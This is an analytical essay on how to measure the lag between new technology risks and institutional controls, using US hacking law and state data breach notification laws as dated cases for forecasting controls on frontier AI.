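# How long institutions take to control new technology risks, and what that implies for frontier AI

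## How the delay between a new risk and its controls is measured

New technologies regularly make some kind of harm possible, or common, before anyone has a settled way of limiting it. For example, companies kept customer records on computers for decades before any American law required them to tell customers when those records were stolen. Writers on law and technology call this interval a regulatory lag or a governance lag. It ends when an institution, such as a legislature, puts a control in place. Standards bodies, accountants and large customers that question their suppliers have also introduced controls.

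Forecasters study the delay between a new risk and its controls because AI is now going through that delay. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change each year. To estimate when their developers will face compulsory audits, or a regulator with the power to block a release, a forecaster can look at the particulars of AI, such as which bills are before Congress, who is lobbying whom, and how the last incident affected public opinion. A forecaster can also look at how long comparable controls took to arrive for earlier technologies. The past cases treated as comparable are the reference class, and how often, or how soon, something happened in those cases is the base rate. The forecaster can start with the base rate and then adjust the estimate in either direction for the particulars of AI. Some controls on frontier AI already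 exist, so each kind of control needs its own forecast.

Forecasting from past cases works only if the forecaster measures the delay the same way in each case. If the delay for one technology is measured from invention to first statute, and for another from first scandal to first fine, the average of the two is meaningless.

### Risks and controls

A risk category is a kind of harm that a technology makes newly possible or common, such as theft of personal records held on computers. The delay is measured separately for each harm because one technology usually brings several. Cars brought collisions, exhaust fumes and lead in the air, and the rules on each have their own history.

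A control is a practice, standard, audit, contract term or law meant to reduce or reveal a risk. For example, a law requiring companies to disclose thefts of records counts as a control. It doesn't directly prevent theft, though it may change how much companies spend on security. The list below orders controls roughly by how much outside compulsion backs them, from least to most.

| Kind of control | How it works | Who checks |
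|---|---|---|
| Buyer questionnaire | A customer asks a supplier about its safeguards before signing a contract | Often nobody; the supplier answers for itself |
| Voluntary standard | An expert body publishes practices that firms may adopt | The firm, or an assessor it hires |
| Attestation | An independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's statements about its controls | The accountant |
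| Disclosure law | A statute obliges firms to report a harm or publish their practices | Courts and public officials, mostly after the fact |
| Supervised regime | A public authority can demand documents, inspect, order changes and impose fines | The authority, on a continuing basis |

The ranking orders controls by how strongly they compel compliance, which is a poor guide to how much they change behavior. A supplier may change more in response to a questionnaire from a customer who provides half its revenue than in response to a statute that no prosecutor uses. Weaker controls probably arrive sooner, since fewer people have to agree to them, but this needs to be checked against the dates.

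Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, recommends using the weaker controls, known as "soft law", which are standards and codes that no state enforces. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he adapts Churchill's remark about democracy, writing that soft law may be the worst way to govern AI except for all the others. His longer article, *Governance of Emerging Technologies as a Wicked Problem* (2020), argues that no single instrument is best and that governments should combine several imperfect ones. If he is right, "when will AI come under control?" has no single answer even in principle, and a forecaster has to ask the question separately for each row of the table.

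### Start dates and stop dates

The measure itself is a subtraction:

lag = date of the stop event − date of the start event

Two events are practical starting points for measuring the delay. First commercial use is the date from which ordinary customers could buy or use the technology. First widely reported harm is the date on which the public could learn that something had gone wrong. This second date often coincides with a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, but newspapers may report small harms for years before one of them prompts a legislature to act.

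Five stop events cover most of what people mean when they say that control has arrived:

- the first voluntary standard
- the first binding rule enacted
- the rule in force
- the first penalty
- majority coverage, the point at which more than half of the relevant firms, buyers or jurisdictions are under the control

Two start events and five stop events give ten possible lags for a single risk category, and these can differ by decades. A lag is negative if the control came before the start event, as when a legislature acts on a warning. Statisticians call a case censored if the control had not arrived when observation ended, so only a minimum lag is available.

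Measuring the delay requires first checking whether an existing rule already covered the new conduct. Fraud statutes, for example, applied to computer fraud from the first attempt. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 defence of legal restraint discussed below, emphasizes general laws that predate the technologies they now govern. For those laws the delay is zero or negative, so counting only statutes that name the technology in their titles will overstate how long people went unprotected.

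### Four parts of a lag

Economists faced a similar problem in measuring how long governments take to respond to recessions. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the total lag into three parts: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He noted that accurate forecasting could make the recognition lag negative, but that forecasters' record gave little hope of this. Automatic responses, such as unemployment payments that rise when people lose their jobs, have no recognition lag. The general statutes described in the previous paragraph play much the same role in controlling technology.

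Dividing the delay into four parts is more useful for technology controls, because a law can exist for years before it binds anyone and can bind a few firms for years before it binds most of them.

| Part | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | First commercial use | First widely reported harm |
| Decision | First widely reported harm | First binding rule enacted |
| Implementation | First binding rule enacted | Rule in force |
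| Coverage | Rule in force | Majority coverage |

The four parts add up to the whole interval from first commercial use to majority coverage. For a voluntary control, publication of the standard replaces enactment, and the implementation time is zero because firms may adopt the standard at once. The sum excludes the first penalty, which shows that somebody enforces the rule. The first penalty normally comes after the rule is in force and may come before or after majority coverage.

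The date that separates recognition from decision is the least certain of these dates. Engineers often know of a weakness long before newspapers report it, and deciding when a harm was "widely reported" takes judgement. Separating the two periods is still useful for forecasting. Once a harm has been widely reported, the recognition period is over, so a forecaster who adds the full historical lag to today's date counts that period twice.

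### Computer intrusion in the United States

The American response to hacking shows how much the measured delay depends on the choice of dates. The dates below come mainly from *Regulatory lags for New Technology [2013 notes]*, notes from June 2013 that their author later posted on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

In the mid-1960s, hobbyists discovered that a simple device called a blue box could be used to make free calls by imitating the tones that telephone exchanges used to route them. People who did this became known as phone phreaks. In 1971, Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, who later founded Apple, were selling blue boxes. As telephone companies moved to digital equipment, the more technical phreaks turned to exploring the exchanges themselves. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. The US Secret Service began a long investigation of card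 fraud in 1989. This led to Operation Sundevil, the 1990 crackdown usually treated as the start of serious enforcement.

| Count from | To the 1986 Act | To Operation Sundevil, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of blue boxing, about 1965 | 21 years | 25 years |
| Blue boxes on sale, 1971 | 15 years | 19 years |

The crackdown came four years after the Act. The lag can therefore be measured as 4, 15, 19, 21 or 25 years without any dispute about the facts. Congress had also passed a narrower computer crime law in 1984, and measuring to that law instead would shorten both figures in the middle column by two years.

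The summary list in the 2013 notes gives a delay of about 30 years for hacking, longer than any in the table. A 30-year delay that began in the mid-1960s would end in the mid-1990s. The only event in the notes from that time is Julian Assange's 1995 fine in Australia, which followed a raid in 1991, so the figure is better read as "decades" than as a measurement.

Neither start date in the table is quite a standard one, since about 1965 marks the first misuse and 1971 the sale of a tool for misuse. Telephone companies complained of their losses, but the notes give no date for the complaints, so the 21 years cannot be divided between recognition and decision. It is also debatable whether the dates concern the same risk, because a phreak in 1965 was stealing telephone service, while the 1986 Act concerned access to computers. Someone who regards these as different harms will choose a later start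 date and get a shorter lag, and it is hard to say that they would be wrong.

The count could arguably start even before the first misuse. In a discussion of consumer drones under the LessWrong copy of the notes, one commenter proposed counting from the year in which a civilian could first have bought a cheap drone and turned it into a weapon, whether or not anyone had. The commenter wanted to measure how well a political system copes with new threats, and argued that a threat exists once misuse is feasible. For catastrophic risks, that is surely the date one would like to have, but feasibility leaves no record, and two honest researchers could place it five years apart. The dates of first commercial use and first reported harm are cruder measures, but other people can check them.

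The hacking case also shows why measuring the delay only up to a law's enactment can mislead. According to the notes, few cases reached court before 1990 because the police lacked both laws and expertise. Congress could supply the laws in a single vote, but the expertise took longer to develop, and prosecutions stayed sporadic and light for some time after the Act. A forecast of the lag's end based on the bill's progress would have been about four years too early.

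### Earlier attempts to define the lag

The 2013 notes also distinguish regulatory delay from regulatory lag, a distinction later writers have mostly dropped. Regulatory delay is the time a feasible technology waits for a regulator's permission. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology becoming feasible and a regulation that reacts to it. A new drug awaiting a licence is subject to delay, while software and AI, which mostly needed no permission when the notes were written, are subject to lag. The distinction matters for choosing a reference class, because a short approval time for medicines is no evidence of how soon a government will react to something already on the market.

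The notes say, with some justification, that researchers had concentrated on heavily regulated industries and rarely compiled data on lags. The only statistic the notes take from other work illustrates the problem. In this 1979 finding on car insurance, the period of price changes was 11 months in unregulated American states and 21 months in regulated ones. This measures how much regulation slows a firm down, so it is evidence about delay rather than lag. Apart from hacking, the notes offer two estimates of their own, more than five years for high-frequency trading and more than six for self-driving cars. Both are censored, meaning that the lag had not ended when it was measured.

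The author concluded from this that governments respond on the timescale of political cycles, and that AI could advance from modest to overwhelming capability over five years or more without meaningful political control. Three estimates, two of them unfinished, are not enough to support that conclusion, though it may be right. Other readers on LessWrong doubted the comparison itself. One argued that the cases in the notes never threatened the political system or social stability, and were only areas where the state was in no hurry to extend its authority. On that view, a slow response to phone phreaks is weak evidence of how quickly a government would respond to a danger that frightens it.

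*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives more careful definitions. Embodied AI means AI in machines that act physically, such as warehouse robots. Liu argues that governance lag is a deeper risk than job loss, because the lag determines whether governments can detect and limit job losses, safety risks and concentrated market power before these become entrenched. Some features of the technology make it hard to keep up with. Improvements in a shared AI model could spread across many industries at once. Control may become concentrated among the suppliers of models and platforms, far from the workplaces affected. Robots can also take over tasks within a job long before anyone loses the job, and employment statistics will generally miss this change because they record whether a worker has a job. Liu distinguishes three lags.

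Observational lag is the time until robot deployment and its effects on tasks become reliably visible. Its indicators are how often firms report, how late the reports are, and what share of deployments they cover. Institutional lag is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

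Observational lag corresponds fairly well to recognition, and institutional lag covers decision and some of implementation. Distributive lag has no counterpart in the four-part split because it measures how long help takes to reach the people a technology has hurt, while the other lags measure how long it takes to restrain those who build or use it. Liu adds that the three lags need not occur in order. For example, wages can fall in an industry that officials observe well, and institutions can remain badly suited to a problem despite adequate data.

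Liu's test for when a lag ends is the most useful part of the article for a forecaster. The lag ends with a substantive response, which is one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Excluding statements is right, since AI policy has produced a great many of them. The test is still looser than "first binding rule enacted", because opening a formal review ends the lag even if the review leads to nothing. Liu also notes that a government may respond quickly to the deployments it can see while most deployments go unreported. A short lag is therefore not much of an achievement if the response covers only ten per cent of deployments.

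### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The argument about why these lags exist is older than the measurements. Marchant calls the lag the pacing problem and, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), defines it as "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The fullest treatment is a volume of essays edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant's chapter argues that legislators write rules as if the technology will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower.

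The chapter's example of a fixed picture is an American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of increasingly severe duties to the ozone standard then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard periodically. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the schedule stopped making sense. The subtraction above shows no delay in this case, because the rule was already in force when it went out of date. A lag measures when a control arrives, and a separate measure would be needed for how long the control keeps working.

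Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the idea of a race between law and technology. Saying that law falls behind technology assumes that both are at some measurable stage of progress, but nobody has explained how to measure it. Bennett Moses identifies four problems that the metaphor groups together: a new activity may need a special law, it may be unclear how existing law applies, existing law may cover too much or too little, or a rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener, raise none of these problems and require no legislation.

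This objection works well against sentences such as "law is twenty years behind", but less well against a lag between two dated events, which implies nothing about the speed of law in general. The objection does limit where the measure is useful. Start and stop dates work well for the need for a special law, but badly for legal uncertainty, which a run of court decisions may settle gradually, with no single end date. The can opener example also points to a sampling problem, because a list of technologies that eventually got laws leaves out those that never needed any and those that needed them but never got them.

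David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained the difficulty differently in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a new technology is still easy to control, too little is known about its harmful consequences to justify controlling it, "but by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody could then have foreseen air pollution or leaded petrol. Today the effects are plain, but everything from housing to employment depends on cars.

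The pacing problem is about relative speed, so a fast enough legislature would solve it. Collingridge's dilemma would remain, because even a legislature that could act overnight would not have known in 1908 what to enact. Genus and Stirling show that Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, avoiding dependence on a few very large installations, and preferring decisions that people can easily reverse once they discover a mistake. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog opposed to most technology regulation, therefore seems wrong both to call the dilemma a restatement of the pacing problem and to treat pre-emptive control as its implied solution.

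Croy sees a problem with the recommendation, however. Reversibility costs money, and in the early years nobody can estimate how much of it is worth buying. If air pollution was unforeseeable in 1908, so was the price of monitoring it. Croy answers that most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Someone considering the electric car in 1990, for example, could predict its consequences far better than someone considering the petrol car in 1908.

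The record of environmental regulation supports Croy. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on about forty years of such regulation, finds that controls usually trailed the technology and then often caught up. Countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to reduce the cars' emissions. Control worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, since the chemistry of an exhaust gas is the same whatever engine produces it. It worked worst where the way the technology caused harm was also new, where the risk depended heavily on how people and governments reacted, or where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined capability. General-purpose AI fits that last description well, which is a reason to expect the recognition part of its delay to be long for some harms and short for others, such as fraud, that are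 already well understood.

### Whether a lag is a failure

Most people who write about the pacing problem treat the lag as a fault as well as a quantity, and Andrew Askland's introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues gives the reasons. Courts and legislatures apply principles to facts, so they will decide badly if they do not understand the facts. Following a technology from the start is easier than trying to master it just before it reaches the market. Most importantly, technologies become locked in. Once other systems depend on them, the law may be unable to impose an alternative, even if everyone can see that it would have been better.

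Others argue that waiting has a value of its own. In *The Value of Waiting*, Will Rinehart (2025), who writes on technology policy for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the financial concept of a real option to regulation. A real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. It has value even while unused because its holder can wait for better information. Rinehart argues that regulators who don't act now can usually act later, and that acting now gives up flexibility that would have been valuable once the real problems became clear. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reaches a similar position through legal theory. It argues that technological forecasts are unreliable, that early statutes invite biased enforcement and capture by industry, and that courts should extend general law case by case.

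Critics object that waiting leaves the public exposed. Rinehart replies that waiting does not mean an absence of law, because in early 2025 there were already more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection powers and the courts. This is a fair point about familiar harms, but it is less convincing about new ones, because a count of documents does not show whether any of them covers the risk in question.

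Those who see lags as failures reply that the option to act later can expire. *Future Proofing Law* describes a debate over household devices connected to the internet, in which privacy advocates wanted legal requirements immediately and IBM advised waiting. The article traces the wait-and-see attitude to what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain called the procrastination principle, which assumes that most problems can be solved later. That assumption fails when lock-in makes a problem impossible or much harder to solve later, or when harm is sudden and irreversible. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it as a success when controls lag and then catch up, but only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime.

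Waiting another year to impose a control is worthwhile when the expected gain from a better-informed control is larger than the harm done during that year plus the added difficulty of imposing it later. Both camps can accept this, but they disagree about how much can be learned in a year, how fast a technology becomes entrenched, and whether there will be any warning before the worst harms.

The rule assumes that a government can act as soon as it has learned enough. It leaves out the time needed to decide on a control and implement it, which dated cases can provide. If those steps take eight years, a government that waits two years for better evidence will have its control after ten. Friedman similarly feared that an economic policy with a long and variable lag might take effect after conditions had changed and make matters worse. Rinehart suggests that detection matters more than prevention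 for existential risks, those that threaten human survival. That can be true only if an effective control can be in place after detection and before the harm occurs.

The delay is sometimes very short. The US Securities and Exchange Commission published new trading-halt rules about five weeks after the "flash crash" in share prices of May 2010, according to a source quoted in the 2013 notes. But the Commission already supervised the exchanges and had the authority to approve such rules. If no supervisor exists yet, the delay after detection also includes the time a legislature takes to create one.

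## Data breach notification laws

A data breach notification law requires an organization that loses control of people's personal records to tell those people. Such a law can work without a supervisor, since a legislature can introduce it in one short statute and leave enforcement to the courts and the state's attorney general. All fifty American states have passed one, California first in 2002 and Alabama last in 2018. These laws provide fifty dated cases of states applying the same control to the same risk, but the cases are far from independent because legislatures copied one another.

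### What the laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) covers state agencies and anyone who does business in California, if they own or license computerized personal information. They must notify every California resident whose unencrypted information they know or reasonably believe an unauthorized person has acquired. Personal information means a name together with a Social Security, driver's licence or state identity card number, or with a financial account number and the code needed to use it. A company that stores data for someone else must tell the owner immediately. If individual letters would cost more than $250,000 or go to more than 500,000 people, the organization may use email, its website and statewide media instead. Customers injured by a violation can sue.

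Notice must go out "without unreasonable delay", though police can ask for it to be postponed. California's 2002 statute set no deadline in days. The draft text of a later bill set a limit of 30 calendar days (LegiPlex, *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*), and the bill became law on 3 October 2025, 23 years after the original statute (CalMatters, *SB 446*, 2025).

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, describe two ways disclosure should reduce harm. People notified of a breach can alert their bank, close accounts, or freeze their credit file so that a thief cannot borrow in their name. Firms have to pay for notification letters and call centres and also face bad publicity, which gives them a reason to spend more on security beforehand. This incentive should apply even to firms that have never had a breach.

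The duty to notify depends on where the customer lives. An Oregon retailer that loses the records of Californians must notify them under California's law, wherever the computers were. At least 25 states require notice once someone has probably acquired the data, while others require it only if harm is likely. Where a statute sets a maximum civil penalty, the amount ranges from $10,000 in Arizona and Arkansas to $500,000 in Florida.

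Industry objected from the start. The Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds, wrote to the California bill's author that one member with 15 million shareholders would spend about $5 million on postage for every breach. It also argued that hackers would enjoy the publicity, and that a firm could escape the duty to notify by never checking for break-ins. The last objection is a good one, because the duty begins only when the firm discovers a breach or is told of one. Skinner (2003), in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act*, agrees that the statute doesn't require monitoring, but thinks courts might require it under contract or negligence law.

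### The California law and the payroll database

The events leading to California's law were more complicated than the usual account, given by InformationWeek among others, that the state passed it after a hacker broke into a state payroll database. The dates below for the bill come from Plural Policy's legislative history, *SB 1386* (2002), and the dates for the break-in come from the Associated Press and UC Davis' *UC not impacted by recent hacking of controller files*.

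| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2002 | Senator Steve Peace introduces SB 1386 |
| 5 April 2002 | An intruder enters the payroll database |
| 11 April 2002 | The Senate passes the bill, 32–0 |
| 7 May 2002 | The state discovers the intrusion |
| 24 May 2002 | Officials announce it |
| 6 June 2002 | Peace amends the bill in the Assembly |
| 25 September 2002 | The governor signs it |
| 1 July 2003 | The law takes effect |

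The bill was seven weeks old when the intruder broke into the state personnel database, and the Senate had passed it almost four weeks before anyone noticed the intrusion. The database held names, Social Security numbers and payroll deductions for about 265,000 state employees. Governor Gray Davis, who later signed the bill, was one of them, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *Hackers Break Into State Personnel Computers*.

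However, the Senate had probably voted for something rather different from the final law. Skinner writes that Peace reworked the existing bill after the break-in to address what had gone wrong at the data centre. The first amendment came thirteen days after the announcement. By 14 June, when the Investment Company Institute sent its letter, the bill required businesses to disclose breaches. So the break-in seems to have changed the bill's content as well as its chances of passing. It also helped that a bill was already in progress, because state legislatures accept new bills only until a filing deadline, as Romanosky and colleagues explain.

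Lobbying then appears to have narrowed the duty. The June text required notice if an unauthorized person had accessed the information or might have, and the Institute complained that this covered an employee who opened the wrong file by accident. The version the California Legislature passed required notice only if there was a reasonable belief that someone had acquired the data, and it made an exception for employees acting in good faith. The bill met some resistance in committee, including a 16–7 vote in August, but passed the full Assembly 78–0.

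Joe Simitian, then a member of the Assembly, introduced a twin bill, AB 700. According to IAPP's *California Sen. Joe Simitian hopes others pick up the privacy torch* (2012), he held hearings and sought advice from the privacy scholar Deirdre Mulligan before proposing legislation. *State Agencies Disclose Any Breach of Security of Computer Data Systems* (2002), a memo on the new law, dates AB 700's enactment to 29 September, four days after SB 1386. Simitian later attributed the result partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures", which is a reason not to treat the timing as the product of a regular process.

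From introduction to signature, SB 1386 took a little over seven months. Counted from the 6 June amendment, it took less than four, and if the duty to notify was new in June, that is the better measure of how long the legislature spent on it. Firms then had nine months to prepare. (Romanosky and colleagues give six, but the dates in the statute make it nine.)

California therefore enacted the law four months after the break-in was announced. That is a short lag, but a somewhat misleading one, because identity theft was already an old problem. According to Skinner, credit reporting agencies counted 35,235 cases in 1992 and 522,922 in 1997. Congress made identity theft a federal crime in October 1998, by which time the harm was certainly public knowledge. California took almost four years from then to require notice.

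### How the law spread to other states

For nineteen months after the California law took effect, no other state had one in force. In February 2005, ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, wrote to about 35,000 Californians to tell them that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts with the company and bought personal records. ChoicePoint at first notified only Californians. Attorneys general in other states demanded that it notify their residents too, and it agreed. The number of people affected eventually reached 163,000.

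The ChoicePoint breach was a focusing event, and the public learned of it because one state already had a disclosure law. That first law thus produced the evidence that persuaded other legislatures to pass their own. ChoicePoint was not the only influence, since Bank of America and the data broker LexisNexis announced large data losses of their own within a month, but they too had that state's law to consider. Congress held at least four hearings on the subject that year.

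The table's figures up to 2009 come from Romanosky and colleagues, who counted laws from the date they took effect. They used half-year periods and assigned laws that took effect late in one period to the next, so a few laws may appear a year late. The later rows use the effective dates of the remaining five statutes.

| Year | State laws taking effect | Total in force |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 |
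| 2004 | 0 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |
| 2011 | 1 (Mississippi) | 46 |
| 2014 | 1 (Kentucky) | 47 |
| 2017 | 1 (New Mexico) | 48 |
| 2018 | 2 (Alabama and South Dakota) | 50 |

The number of states with a breach notification law in force reached 26, a majority, in 2006, about three years after California's law took effect. In 2005, governors signed most of the laws that took effect in 2006. The twenty-sixth state probably enacted its law in the first half of 2006, about three and a half years after California enacted its own.

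Alabama was the last state to enact a breach notification law, but South Dakota's was the last to take effect. South Dakota's governor signed its law on 21 March 2018, and Alabama's governor signed a week later. Alabama's law took effect on 1 June and South Dakota's on 1 July. The last enactment came fifteen and a half years after the first, and the last law took effect exactly fifteen years after the first did.

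| Count from | To California's enactment | To a majority of states in force | To the last state in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal identity theft law, October 1998 | 3.9 years | 7 to 8 years | 19.7 years |
| Payroll break-in announced, May 2002 | 0.3 years | about 4 years | 16.1 years |

Counting the states that had passed laws understates how quickly the laws reached firms. Any company with even one customer in California had to prepare for that state's rule in 2003, and some analysts expected the rule to become national policy in practice. ChoicePoint's conduct suggests they were only partly right, because the company at first sent letters only to Californians, as the law required, and notified people elsewhere after officials and the press objected. Most firms may therefore have been covered by 2003, but most of the people whose records they held were not covered until later.

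In their study of the laws' effects, Romanosky and colleagues found no tendency for states with the most identity theft to pass bills faster or to adopt laws in earlier years. They got the same result when they modeled each state's chance of adopting a law at a given time. New Mexico, which was among the dozen states with the most reported identity theft per head, did not adopt one until 2017.

Copying explains the pattern better. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 1969 study by the political scientist Jack Walker, who followed 88 kinds of state law and argued that legislators avoid being first but find it hard to hold out once a policy looks normal. The spread of breach laws fits that description, with a long wait, a rush, and a few late adopters. Because a state could borrow both the reasons and the wording from its neighbours after 2005, the fifty lags carry much less information than fifty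 independent decisions would.

### How long the bills took

For 41 states, Romanosky and colleagues could trace the whole route from the filing of the bill to the date the law took effect.

| Step | Median | Mean | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing to signature | 4.0 months | 5.3 months | 0.8 months | 21.5 months |
| Signature to effect | 4.2 months | 5.1 months | 0 months | 15.0 months |
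| Filing to effect | 9.1 months | 10.2 months | 2.4 months | 29.9 months |

The middle row covers 45 states. The medians do not add up exactly because each one comes from a different state. Nearly everything here happened within a year or so, and much of the variation is procedural, since legislatures meet at different times and commonly have new laws take effect at the start of January or July.

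Nine months is a small part of most of the lags above. The typical state had a law in force seven to eight years after Congress made identity theft a crime, so about nine-tenths of that time had passed before anyone filed the bill that became law. The legislative process takes up roughly a quarter of the lag measured from when California's law took effect. It is a large part only of the lag measured from ChoicePoint's disclosure, because most of the waiting was over by then.

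These figures leave out failed attempts. A bill that dies has to start again in a later session, and the table measures time only from the version that succeeded. In California, for example, Joe Simitian, by then a state senator, sought later amendments to require clearer notification letters and notice to the state attorney general. According to Simitian's *SB 24* (2011), Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed earlier versions in 2008, 2009 and 2010, and Governor Jerry Brown signed the fourth in August 2011. The change took months from the last filing, but about three years from the first version to reach a governor.

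For a forecaster, a newly filed bill is therefore a late signal, because if it is going to pass, the control is usually less than a year away. The filing is much weaker evidence of whether the bill will pass, since a typical two-year session brings around 5,000 bills and the 41 cases include only bills that passed. A control may also be only a few years away when no bill has been filed. In January 2005 most states had no breach law in prospect, and two years later most had one in force.

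### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

These laws are hard to evaluate by counting breaches, because requiring firms to report breaches raises the count. Researchers have instead used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) first examined complaints from 2002 to 2006. They compared changes in complaints between states that adopted a law and states that had not, controlling for permanent differences between states and for national trends. They found no statistically significant effect. This was weak evidence that the laws had failed, since only 28 states had them by the end of 2006 and most of those laws were new.

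With three more years of data, Romanosky and colleagues estimated a fall of 5.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 9.8 per cent). The full dataset covered all fifty states over sixteen half-year periods. The estimate in the journal version (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) was 6.1 per cent.

The effect is less certain than those two figures suggest. In the working paper, the fall in complaints per head of population was about 4 per cent and only marginally significant. The reduction appeared a year after adoption but not clearly at six or eighteen months. Stricter laws did no better than lenient ones, which is odd if the laws work by frightening firms into better security.

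The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The 5.7 per cent comes from a regression on all identity theft complaints, including those that began with a lost wallet or stolen post, though the abstract describes it as a reduction in theft caused by breaches. Disclosure laws should affect only theft caused by breaches. If breaches cause 30 per cent of identity theft, the upper figure the working paper gives for cases with a known cause, theft from breaches would have to fall by about 19 per cent to reduce the total by 5.7 per cent. A fall that large is possible, but it is a lot to expect from notification letters.

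Many recipients did not act on the letters. According to Romanosky and colleagues, fewer than one in ten of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring, and one survey found that 44 per cent of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. The costs to firms were not always severe either. ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees, but it survived and became a takeover target. The penalties in its main federal settlement rested on laws about credit reporting and unfair trade practices that predated breach notification laws.

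Other problems push the estimate towards zero. People who have read about breaches may be more likely to report identity theft, which would make a successful law look less effective. Romanosky and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers in each state. National companies also sometimes notify customers everywhere, as ChoicePoint eventually did, so residents of states without a law received some of the benefit of other states' laws. A comparison between states cannot detect an effect that all of them share. On balance, the laws probably reduced identity theft slightly, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

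A later study by Aniket Kesari of New York University helps explain why the average is small (its abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*). Kesari applied a method called staggered synthetic control to complaint rates since 2000. The method compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of states that have not yet adopted it, choosing the weights so that the mix matches the adopting state's earlier record. The estimated effect is the gap between the state and the mix that opens after adoption.

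Kesari found that the basic duty to notify consumers and the right to sue had small effects. Requiring firms to notify a state regulator as well reduced complaints by about 10 per cent. Laws that did not exclude low-risk breaches were associated with 4 per cent more complaints, which Kesari calls surprising in the abstract. People may stop reading warnings when they receive too many, but that would explain a lack of benefit better than an increase in complaints. Another possibility is that worried consumers reported more.

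If Kesari is right, the date a state first passed a breach law is a poor guide to when it had an effective control. California began requiring organizations to notify the attorney general of breaches on 1 January 2012, eight and a half years after its original law took effect, according to Inside Privacy's *California amends breach notice law requires notice to state AG*. More than a dozen states had such a requirement by then. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has required notice to regulators since it took effect.

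### Federal reporting rules

Congress could have copied California's law almost as early as other states could. Senator Joe Simitian's 2003 press release, *Simitian online privacy bill becomes law*, noted that the statute had already prompted Senator Dianne Feinstein to propose a national version. Twenty years later, Congress had passed breach rules for particular sectors, such as health care, but had not created a general duty to notify consumers. For a forecaster, this is a censored case with a lag of at least two decades.

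Congress had a focusing event that could have prompted a federal notification law. In May 2006, the Department of Veterans Affairs lost a hard drive with sensitive records of about 26.5 million veterans and their spouses, according to a 2007 U.S. Senate committee report. That was roughly a hundred times as many people as the California payroll break-in had exposed. But many states had their own laws by then, which reduced the need for a federal one and made its terms contentious. Companies wanted a single national rule to replace the state laws, while consumer advocates feared that it would be weaker than the best of them.

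Later federal rules require disclosure to other audiences. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on disclosing cyber incidents in 2011. The Commission proposed a rule in March 2022 and adopted it sixteen months later, in July 2023. The rule requires public companies to disclose a serious cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023, five months after adoption, and smaller ones from June 2024. Although the Commission already had the powers it needed, it took twelve years to move from guidance to a specific rule, compared with five weeks to introduce trading halts after the flash crash.

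Implementation has been slowest for critical infrastructure, such as power, water and hospitals. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022, ten months after a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline and caused fuel shortages on the East Coast. The act requires covered organizations to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. But these requirements don't take effect until the agency issues a final rule defining which organizations and incidents are covered. The agency published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026.

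Even on that revised schedule, the rule would come more than four years after the statute, whereas the median state breach law took effect 4.2 months after it was signed. The state laws contained their own definitions, so they could operate as soon as they took effect. Congress left the definitions to an agency, which had to draft them, consult the affected industries and answer their objections. A forecaster who sees a bill pass should therefore check whether it imposes the duty itself or requires another body to write it.

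## Vendor security questionnaires and SOC 2 audits

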